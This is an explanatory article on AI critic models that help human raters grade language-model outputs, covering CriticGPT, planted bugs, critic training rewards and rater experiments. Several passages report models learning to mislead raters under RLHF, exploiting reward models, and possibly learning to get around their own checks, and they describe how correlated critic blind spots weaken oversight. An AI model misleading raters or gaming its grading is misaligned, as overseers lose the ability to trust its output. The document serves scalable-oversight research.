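# AI critics that assist human raters, and the influence they may give back to the system being rated

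## Why human raters are given AI critics, and what the worry is

As part of training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, companies pay people called raters to grade a model's answers, then train the model to earn better grades. The model being graded is the evaluated system. Raters miss many errors, especially in long or technical answers, so developers have begun to give them a critic, a model that reads the question and the answer and writes comments on the answer's flaws. The critic's text is a critique, usually several comments that each point to a passage of the answer. An assisted verdict is a rating or list of flaws from a rater who has seen a critique. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried such critics on summaries in 2022 and later built CriticGPT and a reviewer for its Codex programming tool.

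The critic is often closely related to the model it comments on, and sometimes the two are the same model with different instructions. The critic might then share some of the model's errors and preferences, which could influence the grades that human raters give and that are used to train the model.

### Feedback training and the errors it rewards

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives a formal account of it that reduces to four steps.

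1. The model receives a prompt x and writes two answers, y₀ and y₁.
2. A rater reads both and marks the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model, which predicts raters' verdicts and then stands in for the raters, whose time is expensive. It gives each answer a score R(x, y).
4. The evaluated system goes through further training that raises its scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

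The scores in the third step come from fitting a standard formula for paired comparisons to the verdicts:

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and if one leads by a point, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time.

The four steps measure only whether a rater preferred an answer, not whether it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three quantities: the correctness the developer wants, the approval a rater short of time gives, and the reward model's prediction of that approval. If raters overlook a certain kind of subtle error and like a confident tone, they will prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher, and training makes such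 answers more common. In the study, students judging computer programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones will pass such tests, and training against a reward modelled on this kind of checking produced programs that people approved more often, with hardly any gain in correctness.

Training penalises the errors that raters catch, so those become rarer, while the errors raters miss remain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when AI-written research is optimised for human approval, the mistakes that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

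This is a case of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against a small one, and tracked the large one's score, which rose at first and later fell. When they optimised by picking the best of n answers, the gain in the large model's score followed d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original system's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

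Developers can respond by repeatedly going back to the raters for new judgments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from 2018, reproduces a result from Atari games in which an agent learned to exploit a frozen reward model, so that its predicted score climbed while its real game score collapsed. It recommends continuous feedback so that people can spot such exploits and correct them. Wolf and colleagues tested a version of this over four rounds, collecting new verdicts and retraining the reward model each time. The problem shrank from round to round, though a little remained.

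But the "rater" in that experiment was again a model, and its verdicts were treated as true by definition. The same was true in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, not how far raters depart from the facts. New verdicts correct a reward model that has misread the raters, but they don't help when the raters have misjudged an answer, because those raters will approve the same error in the next round. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) acknowledges that RLHF "assumes that humans can accurately evaluate the tasks our AI systems are doing".

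### The case for a critic

The case for AI critics rests on the claim that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's work on summaries, gives a small example. A narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself, and closes by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." Asked to summarise the story's setting, the model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom and added some remarks about the king and the narrator. The one-sentence critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

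A hurried reader would notice nothing odd in the summary. To catch the omission unaided, a rater has to read the whole story and compare it with the summary without knowing what to look for. With the critique, the rater only has to look for a video game and find the word "Minecraft". This saves little work when the text is only a paragraph long. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that summaries are not a hard task, and discusses future tasks where nobody can spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay.

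Jan Leike, who worked on these critics, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. He also lists exceptions. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Rewriting code from scratch could also be less work than finding a flaw its author hid on purpose, if the reviewer isn't allowed to run the code.

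Using a critic relies only on the narrower claim that a stated flaw is easier to check than to find. This holds for some of those exceptions, since a hidden flaw may be very hard to find but obvious once somebody names the line. It fails when the rater lacks the knowledge to judge the complaint, or when the complaint is wrong in a way that takes further argument to expose. The claim also doesn't cover flaws the critic misses. The rater can check for those only by going over the whole answer, which is the job the critic was there to shorten.

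The idea draws on two older proposals. In recursive reward modelling, the method proposed in the 2018 agenda, people train an assistant on a simple task, use it to help them judge a more capable system on a harder one, and repeat. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In both proposals, the helper can be a copy of the system being judged.

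In experiments with critics, recall is the share of real flaws that a critic or rater reports, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. If an answer has ten real flaws and the critic reports eight flaws, six of them real, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. The other two reports are false alarms, also called hallucinated bugs when the answer is code. A nitpick is a complaint that is true but trivial. Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong and the rater would have done better alone.

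Researchers can count the flaws a critic missed only if they know which flaws an answer contains. For this reason they often use planted flaws, which someone puts into an answer on purpose, rather than natural flaws, which the evaluated system made by itself. The difference matters a good deal when studying how a critic's kinship with the evaluated system affects what it misses, because an error that a person invented may have nothing to do with that system's blind spots.

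### How a system could influence its own grades

Even without any intention to deceive, the system being rated can influence a rater's verdict. It can do so directly, through an answer that sounds confident or quotes only the passages that support its conclusion, or indirectly, through a critic that resembles it.

There are good reasons to choose a critic that resembles the system. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both summaries and critiques, and they expected the critic to know about any mistake the answering side "knows about". Because both roles use the same model, the critic cannot fall behind as the system improves, but it also has the same gaps in knowledge. In its list of limitations, OpenAI wrote that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

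Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, puts the problem in a formula. His subject is software security, where one model writes code and another looks for holes in it, but the algebra carries over. Let b(x) be the probability that the evaluated system makes a certain kind of error on question x, and t(x) the probability that the critic misses that error. Assume that on any single question the two fail independently. Then the probability that an error occurs and gets past the critic is

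P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E stands for the average over all questions. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when both do badly on the same questions. Say that half the questions are easy, with a 10% chance of an error and a 10% chance that the critic misses it, and half are hard, with 50% for each. Both rates average 30%, so one might expect errors to escape on 9% of questions. The real figure is 13%.

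That example doesn't assume that the critic and the system it checks share an origin. Hard questions are hard for everybody, so any critic will show some covariance. Ghanem argues that common origins increase it. As a test, he proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. For critics, that means dividing the miss rate on natural flaws by the miss rate on planted ones. A ratio above one points to correlated failure, but natural flaws may simply be subtler, and only a comparison with a critic of different origin would settle which it is. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check either, and this applies to assisted raters.

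### Degrees of lineage

Lineage is what two models share by descent. It comes in degrees, which run roughly from most to least shared:

- The same weights with another prompt. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and here one model answers and then, under a new instruction, criticises.
- The same checkpoint with other fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some stage of its training. The developer trains one copy further to answer and another to criticise.
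- The same family: models of different sizes or generations from one developer, with much of their data and training method in common.
- One model trained on the other's outputs. The two may come from different companies and have no weights in common, yet habits can pass from one to the other through the text.
- Only public data in common, such as the web pages that nearly every developer collects.

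A related critic shares weights, a checkpoint, a model family or training outputs with the evaluated system. An unrelated critic shares none of these and has at most public data in common with it.

A critic unrelated to the system being rated may still share its errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports strongly correlated forecasting errors among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests overlapping public data as one possible cause. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a code reviewer from another model family is more independent than one from the same family, but will still share blind spots on anything scarce in both sets of training data. The order of the list is therefore a guess about how strongly errors coincide. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) advises against inferring independence from model names or providers, and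 recommends measuring how errors coincide on answers that the optimised system can produce.

### Three forms of indirect influence

The simplest form of the worry is that the model and its critic lack the same knowledge. If the Minecraft story lacked its last two words, only the name "Steve" and the king's odd habits would point to the game. A model that missed the connection would leave the game out of its summary, and a critic with the same gap would leave it out of the critique. Recall would drop, and the rater would not notice a problem. A critic closely related to the model may still catch the omission, since recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, and a model may well notice on a second reading what it got wrong while writing.

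With shared taste, the critic could name the flaw but ignores it or describes it mildly because the answer is written the way the critic would write. The same taste could make the critic too harsh on text in an unfamiliar style, leading to nitpicks and false alarms. An experimenter could detect this by putting the same flaw into answers by different models and comparing the critic's comments. With shared ignorance, the critic would miss the flaw whichever model had written the answer.

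The last form of influence builds up over training. Assisted verdicts train the reward model, the reward model trains the evaluated system, and the system drifts towards answers whose flaws neither the critic nor the rater reports. This is Goodhart's law applied to the critic and rater together, and it would apply even if the critic were unrelated to the system. The problem could get worse if the developer builds each new critic from the latest version of the evaluated system, because the critic would then inherit whatever the previous round rewarded. The 2018 agenda left open whether an assistant's mistakes grow from one round to the next or whether training can reduce them, for instance by using several assistants or by training some to look for such mistakes.

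## How critic models are built and trained

A chatbot with no special training will write a critique if someone asks for one. Further training changes which flaws it mentions and how many. Developers have trained critics to imitate human-written critiques, to write critiques that raters rank highly, and to write critiques that lead to a better answer.

### One model trained by imitation

Saunders and colleagues trained their summary critic by imitation. Paid labellers wrote examples of good output, and the model learned to predict them. A single model learned six tasks together:

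| Task | The model receives | The model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | a question | an answer |
| Critiqueability | a question and an answer | yes or no: does the answer have flaws? |
| Critique | a question and an answer | a comment on a flaw |
| Helpfulness | a question, an answer and a critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Conditional refinement | a question, an answer and a critique | a new answer that deals with the critique |
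| Direct refinement | a question and an answer | a better answer, written without a critique |

Most of these tasks need a model's output as their input, so the team collected examples in rounds. Labellers first wrote summaries. A model trained only on those wrote new summaries, which labellers marked as flawed or sound, criticised and revised. Labellers then marked model-written critiques as helpful or not. After every round, the team trained a model on all the examples collected so far. The full set covered more than 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 stories, news items and Wikipedia articles.

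The training loss was computed only on the labeller's text. On the critique task, for example, it included the critique but not the flawed summary above it.

The yes-or-no tasks also yield scores. The helpfulness score compares the probabilities that the model gives to its two possible replies:

helpfulness = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the critique scores 0.75. The model will write a critique even of a perfect answer, so the critiqueability score can be used to decide whether to ask for one, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to show it. For their experiment with human raters, Saunders and colleagues sampled eight critiques of each summary at different levels of randomness, removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness and displayed the scores next to them.

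The same weights produce the summaries, criticise them and rank the criticisms. If the model fails to recognise a flaw, it may therefore never mention it, or may mention it in one sample out of eight and then rank that sample last. The ranking does carry some information, however. When the model revised its own summaries, picking the critique with the best helpfulness score from a larger batch seemed to give better revisions, although the results were noisy.

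Imitation works best when the examples are reliable. The team also trained models on artificial tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers, where a short program could write a perfect critique by naming a wrong digit and its correct value. No such program exists for summaries, so the critic learned from whatever the labellers noticed. Labellers found its critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model without critique training, but clearly less often than critiques written by people.

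Developers still build critics that share all their weights with the answering model. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains one model to write critiques by imitation, then improves the model with reinforcement learning. The prompt determines whether the model answers or criticises. In *CriticGen* (2026), one model scores an answer, identifies its weaknesses, suggests a change and rewrites the answer, using the same criteria throughout.

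### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, its critic for computer code, using people's rankings of critiques, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). CriticGPT usually reviews Python code from ChatGPT, and it quotes a passage of the answer before each comment.

In one sample from McAleese and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a folder with a similar name would pass this check, so the function would also open files in "/safedir_old". It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated the severity of its other criticisms.

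Ranking critiques of ordinary answers is hard. Besides not knowing which flaws a critique missed, a rater may be unable to check an obscure claim. Style also sways the ranking, and many answers have no serious flaw to find. OpenAI therefore had contractors plant bugs, a step it calls tampering. The whole procedure ran as follows:

1. A contractor edited an answer from ChatGPT to introduce subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
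2. The contractor ran a current critic on the code and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. Seven-point scales covered whether a critique named the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or false alarms, how concise it was, and how good it was overall.
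4. As in ordinary RLHF, OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings and then trained the critic against it, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The check in step 2 filters out easy bugs. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each of three independent attempts, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds nine times in ten passes 27% of the time, while one it finds half the time passes 87.5% of the time. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler for both the critics and the researchers. OpenAI twice replaced the critic that contractors had to beat during the project, so the contractors wrote some bugs to get past ChatGPT and others to get past an early CriticGPT.

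Planting a bug helps raters agree because it gives them a more specific question. Suppose one critique of the file function identifies the loophole but includes a false claim, while another makes two correct but minor remarks. Raters can reasonably disagree about which is better. If they are told that the function accepts "/safedir_old" and asked whether each critique points this out, most will give the same answer. McAleese and colleagues found higher agreement on this question than on any other. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary ChatGPT answers with low ratings, but agreed significantly more when they had a description of a planted bug.

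Agreement matters because the reward model learns from the rankings, and it learns little from contradictory ones. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered answers, the critics did far worse on both natural and planted bugs. The researchers suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model. GPT-4, not contractors, graded this comparison, so the result is less certain than the main findings.

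Training on ranked critiques of planted bugs made the critic much better at finding such bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match it, though they call the extrapolation naive. The critic's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs, which raters had caught in ordinary answers. It had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted, so their ideas of a good hidden bug influenced what it reports.

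McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs, so that the errors look more like those a model makes by itself. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) does this with a programming agent rather than a critic, training it both to break working software and to repair it. Training on both tasks worked better than training on repair alone, and training only on breaking software made the agent worse. If developers used this method for critics, the data would still lack the errors a model makes out of ignorance, because a model that plants a bug on purpose has to know that it is a bug.

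CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions in the study were trained differently from the same checkpoint. The reward model that graded the critiques also started from that checkpoint, and its training data included as many of ChatGPT's ordinary ratings as the computing budget allowed. Both the critic and its automatic grader are therefore related to the evaluated system. The contractors provide independent information because they know where they inserted the bugs.

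### Force Sampling Beam Search

With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT became cautious. Its comments were more often right, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. OpenAI therefore added a search called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews an answer and doesn't change its weights:

1. Begin the critique with the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out a passage of the code, called a highlight, and comment on it. Sample n = 4 continuations.
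2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best k = 2.
3. Take away the end marker of each survivor, along with any last paragraph that has no highlight. Add a new quotation mark, so that the critic has to find another problem, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Score and select again, until there have been d = 4 rounds of sampling.
5. From all the critiques in all rounds, choose the one with the highest value of

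reward model score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the three later rounds extends two surviving critiques in four ways, producing 8. The total is n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 candidates.

For each highlight in a critique, the search adds LENGTH_MODIFIER, a number the developer sets, to the critique's reward score. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 1.2 and two highlights, and another has a score of 0.9 and four highlights. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.3, so the search returns the shorter critique. With 0.2, the totals are 1.6 and 1.7, so it returns the longer one. The choice switches at 0.15, where the totals are equal.

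A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false alarm, so the modifier lets a developer trade precision for recall without retraining. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave between two and five highlights on average, and used four highlights as their standard. They don't know which setting would be best for collecting ratings, because finding out would require gathering ratings and training a new system for each one, which they considered too expensive.

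The search's results also depend on the critic it starts from. Applying the search to ChatGPT with the same reward model made the critiques more complete, but they never reached high precision.

### Rewarding a critic for better answers

Several groups train critics using the revisions their critiques lead to, instead of having people grade the critiques. A model called the actor answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, the actor revises it, and the critic's reward depends on the revised answer. The actor takes the place of the evaluated system.

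Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic on mathematics problems with known answers. They first rewarded the critic whenever the actor, the model that revises the answer, ended up with the right one. The critic became too cautious and tended to leave wrong answers alone. They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the final answer was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive, so that it corrected more errors but also led the actor to abandon more correct answers.

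A simple calculation helps to explain both results. Let p be the probability that the original answer is wrong, as far as the critic can tell. Assume that a critique demanding a change repairs a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b, while a critique that approves the answer leaves it as it was. The critic's expected gain from demanding a change is then

- pa − (1 − p)b, if the reward is 1 for a right final answer
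- pa − 0.2(1 − p)b, if the reward is 1 for a repair and 0.2 for keeping a right answer

With p = 0.3, a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, the gain is −0.09 under the simple reward and about +0.08 under the other. The same critic should therefore approve the answer under one reward and attack it under the other. The conflict disappears if the critic can tell whether the answer is wrong, because p is then close to 0 or 1 and the same choice is better under both rewards.

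Xi and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis from their training curves. Under every version of the reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other, so they split training into two stages. In Stage I, the critic judges whether the answer is correct and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the answer key. In Stage II, it receives 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict was right, minus a penalty for moving too far from the Stage I critic.

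The smaller actor tested, Qwen2.5-3B, a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen, solved 36.9% of the problems in MATH, a standard problem set, without a critic. It reached 44.2% with a critic trained by imitation, 46.1% with the best earlier method that rewards only the revision, and 48.6% with Critique-RL. The Critique-RL critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for that earlier method. On a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the imitation critic lowered the actor's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while Critique-RL raised it to 56.7%. Skipping Stage I lowered accuracy on MATH by only one point, so the benefit seems to come more from rewarding correct verdicts at some stage than from rewarding them first.

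The critic and the actor came from the same base model, and the critic was first trained on critiques written by another version of that model. The reward depends on the answer key, so it still contains information that came from neither the critic nor the actor.

Essays, summaries and conversations have no answer key, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model instead. For each critique, the actor wrote five revisions, and the judge compared each revision with the original answer once in each order. The critic's reward was the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions won, with ties counting as half a win. Seven wins, two ties and one loss would give a reward of 0.8.

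They compared this with a critic rewarded for critiques that the judge liked, whether or not they improved the answer. For a critic built on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, GPT-4 preferred the revised answers 71% of the time before the training. Rewarding critiques that the judge liked raised this to 72%, while rewarding better revisions raised it to 81%, which suggests that the critiques a judge likes are not always the ones that help.

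An answer may also improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this on writing tasks scored out of 100. When the actor revised its text without a critique, the score rose by 0.97 points. It rose by 0.55 with a critique of a different text and by 2.78 with a critique of its own text. About a third of the 2.78-point gain would therefore have come from revising without a critique.

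The judge model reads the task, the original answer, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved, and gives a score from 1 to 10. Critics trained on this score helped the actor more than critics trained on the quality of the critique alone or the revision alone. In a check, a judge from another developer, Claude Opus 4.8, picked the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of judge.

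Kim and colleagues also alternated between training the critic and the actor, both of which started as Qwen3-8B. The critic trained on the actor's current answers, then the actor trained to write more like its own successful revisions, and the cycle ran three times. In a separate test, they trained three critics from the same starting weights, each with a different actor, and used each critic to improve Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with the smaller Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with a small Llama model. Critics with the same starting weights can therefore adapt to the particular system they are trained with.

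Related designs vary the arrangement:

- *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also trains the critic and the actor side by side, here on tasks such as simulated online shopping. The critic's advantage over simply trying again was largest late in training.
- *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, keeps the actor fixed and gives feedback no credit unless the revision visibly improves.
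- *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model to criticise a stronger one. The stronger model then learns to do without the critique what it managed to do with it.

Rewarding correct verdicts has a weakness of its own. If the critic only has to say which of two answers is better, it will be right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, deal with this by going back to critiques that people wrote. From 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, a second model learns to list the key points that a good critique should cover, and it then produces such lists for 48,000 comparisons without any. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its quality is

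q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point is penalized twice as heavily as omitting one. The critic receives this credit only when its verdict is also correct, so plausible reasons can't make up for a wrong verdict.

### The Codex reviewer

CriticGPT reviewed one short piece of code at a time. It could not open the rest of the project or run anything, so it could not find bugs that depended on another file. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and can read the whole project and execute code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it these abilities. Special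 training for code review improved its performance further.

The post sets out the aim of this training but not a detailed reward. A comment should be worth the reader's time, which Trębacz and colleagues express as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a programmer would lose 60 minutes to a real bug later, needs 5 minutes to check a comment, and wastes another 20 on a false alarm. The comment is then worth posting if the chance that it is right exceeds 31%. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that bothers them too often. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

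By contrast, OpenAI tries to catch as many mistakes as possible with the automatic checks that grade a model while it learns to program, even if this causes false alarms. These checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real projects wouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both training and code review, because a programming model that learns to satisfy the checker may pick up habits, such as an overly cautious style, that make it a worse reviewer.

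Grading is again difficult without planted bugs. In a talk about this work, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the speaker says that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct.

The reviewer and the Codex code generator are "the same underlying model with different tasks", so they are about as closely related as the critic and summarizer in OpenAI's 2022 summary experiment. But the reviewer can also run tests, which give it independent information. A failing test is evidence of a bug even if the model would never have suspected one. OpenAI still watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, and acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure this directly.

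Reviewers with access to the whole project have since become common. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests them on 1,800 pull requests that introduced bugs people later confirmed. Counting its five most serious comments, the best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was accepted and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how many comments were false alarms. Some reviewers also trusted misleading descriptions in the pull request or the code, so whoever wrote a change, human or machine, could influence the review without sharing any weights with the reviewer.

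### What each reward teaches

These rewards would treat the same critique of the file function differently. If the labellers who reviewed the function had overlooked "/safedir_old" and complained about the error messages instead, imitation would train the critic to make that complaint. The critic might still find the loophole using its security knowledge, but this example would not train it to.

When raters rank critiques, the critic learns to write what convinces them. A comment about the loophole can win even if no rater had noticed the problem, as long as they can follow the explanation. The mistaken complaint about opening files only for reading can also win, if it sounds serious and the raters don't know better. Planting one or a few bugs in each example corrects this for those errors, but the critic's other claims are still left to the raters' judgement.

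A critic rewarded for correct repairs gains nothing by sounding serious. If a test tries to open a file in "/safedir_old", the critic is rewarded only when the revised function refuses. This works only if someone has thought of that test. The critic also learns to write for the actor, the model that revises the code, rather than for a person deciding whether to believe the comment. An instruction to replace one line with another may be all the actor needs, but it would tell a rater very little about what was wrong. For essays and conversations, a judge model decides whether the answer has improved, so the critic is again learning to win approval, this time from another model.

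## Errors found and false alarms raised by raters with a critic

A critic that writes accurate comments can still be of little use, because raters may ignore it or believe only its wrong comments. Measuring whether it helps requires an experiment in which some people see the critiques and others judge the same answers without them. OpenAI ran one with summaries in 2022 and another with computer code in 2024. Both critics are old models now, so the exact figures are out of date, but the trade-off between catching more flaws and raising more false alarms also shaped the later Codex reviewer.

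### Summaries with and without a critic

Saunders and colleagues showed raters a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. The raters had to list as many flaws as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7 and graded the severity of each flaw. The team chose longer passages than the critic was trained on because they expected help to matter more with long texts.

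Each question came with three summaries. The critic's own model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one misleading. The misleading summary had a flaw that would be hard to spot, which its writer explained in a note. Raters saw a summary either alone or with up to eight of the critic's comments, which made six conditions. Six raters who had never seen the passage took one condition each. If they agreed with a comment, they could click to copy it into their list and then edit it.

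Across all three kinds of summary, raters with the critic reported about 50% more flaws.

| Measure | Summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one reported flaw | written by the model | 54% | 78% |
| Mean mark out of 7 | written by the model | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | misleading | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that were valid | misleading | 73% | 71% |
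| Valid flaws reported per summary | misleading | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The two figures for planted flaws each have a standard error of 5 points, so the critic very probably helped, but the true gain could be well below or above 18 points. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Most of the flaws that assisted raters listed came straight from the critic, and raters edited only 15.3% of the comments they used. Assisted raters found more flaws of every severity, with the largest increase in minor ones, and most of the additional complaints were about things the summary had left out. Raters took slightly longer with the critic, mainly because they had more to write down. In an earlier pilot, raters found an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four comments and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

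About the same share of reported flaws were valid with the critic (71%) as without it (73%). But raters reported more flaws with the critic, so they also reported more invalid ones. Dividing the number of valid flaws by the share that were valid gives about 0.85 reported flaws per summary without the critic and 1.35 with it. About 0.23 of these were invalid without the critic and 0.39 with it. The critic therefore increased valid reports by about 55% and invalid ones by about 70%.

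The person who wrote each misleading summary decided which complaints were valid, and knew about the planted flaw but could easily be wrong about other complaints. All of these summaries contained a real flaw, so the test doesn't show how often the critic would lead a rater to mark down a sound summary. This makes it hard to interpret the results for the model's own summaries, where the mean mark fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Raters may have noticed real flaws, given more weight to trivial ones, or accepted false alarms. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

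Samples of the critic's comments show how much valid complaints can differ in importance. One summary, about the American politician Mike Pompeo, contained the phrase "foremost principals". The critic wrote five comments, all about the spelling of "principals", and a rater marked three of them as helpful. Another summary, about measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles, said the city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from hotspots. The critic pointed out that the article makes no such claim. Both complaints count as valid, but only the second corrects something a reader might believe.

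The critic had learned from critiques by the same pool of raters, so it could show a hurried rater what a careful colleague would notice. That is useful, but it is less than finding flaws that no rater would have seen. The number of complaints that were both valid and novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, a difference smaller than its margin of error.

### Code reviews with CriticGPT

For the 2024 experiment, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors who normally rated ChatGPT's answers to write critiques of its Python code. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

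Contractors with the critic began with a form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. They often deleted some of its comments and kept others word for word, but less often reworded a comment or added a new one. The critique therefore largely determined which possible problems they considered.

Other contractors compared four critiques of the same code, with a description of the known bug but without knowing whether a person or a model had written each critique. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unassisted contractors 62.8% of the time, and preferred critiques by contractors with CriticGPT to those by unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so contractors with the critic did no better by this measure than the critic alone. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones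 more than 80% of the time.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, says people with the critic outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure measures which critique a second contractor preferred, not how many bugs each person found. The announcement also reports that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, while the research paper's summary gives 63% as the rate at which critiques by models were preferred to critiques by people. Both are correct because the two rates happen to be almost the same.

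Contractors with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques (they left out fewer serious problems) than contractors without it, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors. The critic therefore mainly improved recall, and the contractors improved precision by removing some of its bad comments. Some of the remaining false alarms would probably never have occurred to a contractor working alone.

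Contractors working with CriticGPT also raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone at the same level of comprehensiveness, whatever search setting the critic used.

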